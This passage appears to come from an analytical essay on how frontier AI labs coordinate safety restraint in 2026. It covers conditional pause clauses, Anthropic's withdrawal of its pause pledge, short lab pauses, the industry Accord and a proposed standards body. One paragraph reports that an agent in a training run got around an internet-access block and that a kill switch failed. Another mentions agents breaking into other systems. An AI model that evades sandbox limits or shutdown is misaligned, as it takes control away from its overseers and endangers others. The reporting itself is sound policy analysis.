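A trigger strategy also makes one lab's restraint conditional on another's, but it deters a breach only if rivals know which act will bring a response and the response would hurt them. OpenAI's clause makes the trigger fairly clear, because a release is public and OpenAI has to announce its reaction. But the response is unlikely to hurt the offender much, because it must not meaningfully increase the danger and must leave OpenAI more careful than the offender. Google's wording does not commit it to any response, so a rival could not predict the consequences of a breach.

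The clauses make more sense as insurance than as deterrents. A lab that fears being the only one to slow down will sign more readily if it can match its rival later. That may be all a pact needs in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the clauses have to deter defection, and they do so only weakly.

Such clauses are also easy to trigger. Any developer can trigger OpenAI's, including one that never made a commitment itself. Suppose each rival has an independent 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The chance that OpenAI could invoke the clause within the year is then 19% with two rivals and 41% with five. A pact whose members responded only to one another's breaches would be less fragile, but it would leave them more exposed to outsiders.

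OpenAI's requirement to stay more careful than the offender limits the damage. If every lab adopted the same rule, safeguards could fall towards the level of the least careful developer but not below it. A rule of matching "the industry" would set no such limit, because each relaxation would lower the standard that the next lab matched.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. A later version added an exception that let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

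In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

Anthropic's new condition depends on a rival's position, whereas OpenAI's depends on a rival's conduct. A rival can therefore end Anthropic's restraint just by catching up, even if it behaves well. If two labs are level and both follow Anthropic's rule, neither has a lead, so neither has to pause, however dangerous their models become, and an auditor would find both fully compliant. If one lab is four months ahead, the rule can hold it back for at most about four months.

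Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause alone was an exit from a commitment to rivals. But Anthropic openly rewrote the policy instead of quietly ignoring it, which gave competitors accurate information about what it would do, as a vague pledge would not have done. The withdrawal also closely fits the theory that a promise to pause alone is self-enforcing only if the lab would have paused anyway. Anthropic withdrew its promise once it judged that rivals would not follow.

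### Slowing down alone in 2026

In July, the signatories of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter asked the US government to support international work on tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but the letter did not commit them to any restraint. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and shows that they agreed on little. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

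OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

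On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a block on internet access. According to Fladgate, an automated kill switch also failed that day, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI announced that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. By the end of the month, OpenAI had also cancelled the planned release of its latest model.

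These pauses show that a lab will sometimes stop without a pact, but not that it would do so to reduce a danger shared by the whole industry. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's systems faces lawsuits and lost customers, so pausing can be its best choice whatever its rivals do, as in the 50% column of the payoff table. Anthropic's later delay of its next model is better evidence of that, because it came before the model existed.

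The delays were also short. A two-week stop uses about an eighth of a four-month lead, and Anthropic's six-week delay uses about a third. Leaders who thought the lead over Chinese developers was about four months could have accepted either delay and still expected to stay ahead.

Rivals kept releasing models during these months. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12 and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. Claude Opus 5.5 followed on September 22, ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. These releases don't prove that anyone took advantage of a pause, because the companies had probably trained the models before the pauses began, and a release date is weak evidence of how fast a company is developing its next model. The labs hold the data that would settle the question, such as how much compute they used for research in August compared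 with July.

Gan's model gives some idea of what one lab's partial restraint could achieve. In its main case, one of three racing labs cuts its research from 50% to 10% of its compute for the whole takeoff period. Its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 46%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. If all three cut to 10%, it would fall to 52%. The real pauses lasted only weeks, so their effect in the model would be much smaller.

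### Endorsing a slowdown without defining it

Berkowitz questioned whether the leaders who endorsed Amodei's essay agreed on what "slow" meant. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman said AI progress should still be rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be". Nobody outside OpenAI can observe how fast the company would otherwise have moved, so rivals could never show that he had broken that promise.

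Hassabis's support may also have committed Google to less than it seemed. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he had stepped down in August from running Google's AI efforts. He endorsed the essay as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he called for the details to be worked through.

Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. Fladgate reports that he argued labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating. If so, Meta is in the 50% column and needs no pact. Otherwise, a pact without Meta would leave out a capable developer with its own data centres.

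On September 12, Amodei and Altman both promised outside evaluators employee-like access, a commitment specific enough to test. Anthropic announced METR's access 33 days later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI took 65 days, and the access it granted was narrower, as its critics pointed out. This is the closest example in the 2026 record of one lab matching another's restraint, but it concerned transparency, which is easier for a lab to offer than slowing down.

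### The Accord by depth and breadth

The Accord is broad among American developers. It includes the companies whose leaders endorsed a slowdown and Meta, whose leader did not. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It does not include Amazon, Microsoft or any developer outside the United States, and Nvidia is mainly a chip supplier.

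The accord requires little change from its signatories, and less from some than from others. OpenAI has had a board committee on safety and security since 2024, and METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before the signing. A company without a board committee or an outside evaluator has more to change. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories accepted no common auditor and no single testing method, although they will meet regularly to set standards.

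This is roughly what the theory of shallow treaties predicts. Because the text does not mention speed, the labs whose leaders had called for slower development could sign alongside one that opposed coordination.

### The Accord's first ten weeks

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House met the signatories on December 3 and announced dates.

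| Due date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

It was therefore too soon in early December to judge compliance. The Accord's deadlines make it easier to check than the 2023 pledges, since anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor by December 31. The deadlines are also easy to meet, because each company writes its own standards and picks its own auditor.

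Outsiders have objected most to the choice of auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, claims that the deal has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells such audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is reasonable. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they assess. Payment is harder to solve. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprinted CNBC report, quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay evaluators, most of which are nonprofits.

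Comparing results across labs will be another problem. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If five auditors use five methods, a rival learns whether each lab satisfied its own auditor, but not which lab is taking more risk.

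The Accord may already have led OpenAI to lower one of its ambitions. OpenAI presented its November agreements with four assessors as meeting its commitments under the Accord, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge of employee-like access. Mowshowitz reads this as an apparent retreat, though he hopes the programme will be a step towards fulfilling the whole pledge. A shallow pact can do harm by giving a company a respectable standard that is lower than the one it had set itself. This single case can't show that the Accord had that effect, since OpenAI might have retreated anyway.

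Labs have also kept signing new declarations. In November ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, a firmer promise than anything in the Accord. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, and that nobody had explained how the promises would be enforced. On December 4 King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles, under which developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National describes these as industry-backed guidelines not meant to shape regulation.

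### Does the Accord change the incentive to race?

Gan applies his takeoff model to the Accord and finds that the Accord would not slow the race. Each lab could still choose how much compute to spend on research, so it would gain as much as before by speeding up. The chance of catastrophe would fall only if the audits improved safety.

Gan then asks how much the audits could achieve if they made every lab spend more on safety.

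| Share of compute spent on safety | Research share of racing labs | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (main case) | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

A fivefold increase in safety spending achieves about 31% of the reduction in the chance of catastrophe that a common rule would achieve with no increase. Part of the benefit is lost because the labs race faster when each step forward is less dangerous. The same thing happens if audits make safety research more productive. If it became 25% more productive and the labs kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising their research share to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%.

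A real lab would probably speed up by less than the labs in the model do. In the 25% row, safety and research together use all of a lab's compute and leave none for customers. Labs in the model can do this because their payoff does not include revenue from customers during the takeoff period, but a real lab has to keep selling its services to pay for its chips. If real labs did speed up by less, the audits would do more good than the table suggests.

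Gan lists this omission among the model's limits, along with the fixed research shares that keep labs from responding to one another. Compute also grows at a set rate whatever the labs do, and safety learning does not increase with total compute. Gan adds that the model does not measure how well the Accord's monitoring and oversight work.

The most important of these limits for a pact is that labs in the model choose once and cannot respond to rivals. The model therefore gives no value to the information that evaluators inside each lab could provide for a later limit on speed. But the Accord does not require companies to publish audit results, as Gan notes, and rivals cannot respond to findings they do not see. So the claim that the Accord leaves the incentive to speed up unchanged is well supported for its present terms, but would be much less certain if auditors also reported each lab's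 research compute to the other signatories.

### A standards body without a law behind it

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported on September 15 that the three companies were discussing going further by exploring a self-regulatory body. Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gave its reported name. The body would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American securities brokers.

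FINRA can fine and expel its members, which none of the AI pledges allows. Its power comes from federal law, which generally requires firms that deal with the public as brokers to belong, so expulsion usually ends a firm's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a US government agency, supervises FINRA. Altman told employees that the AI body would have to come about without relying on the US government to lead, according to Business Today. If such a body expelled an AI lab, the lab could keep selling its models.

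Not every large lab wants the standards body either. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to the broader plan for shared limits, in which a few labs from one country would write the rules under an antitrust waiver. He later signed the Paris call, so he seems to object mainly to who sets the rules.

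Without legal force, the body would depend on customers and insurers to favour its members. Its founders could at least agree on a common way to count research compute, but CNA's account of the December milestones mentions neither the body nor such a method.
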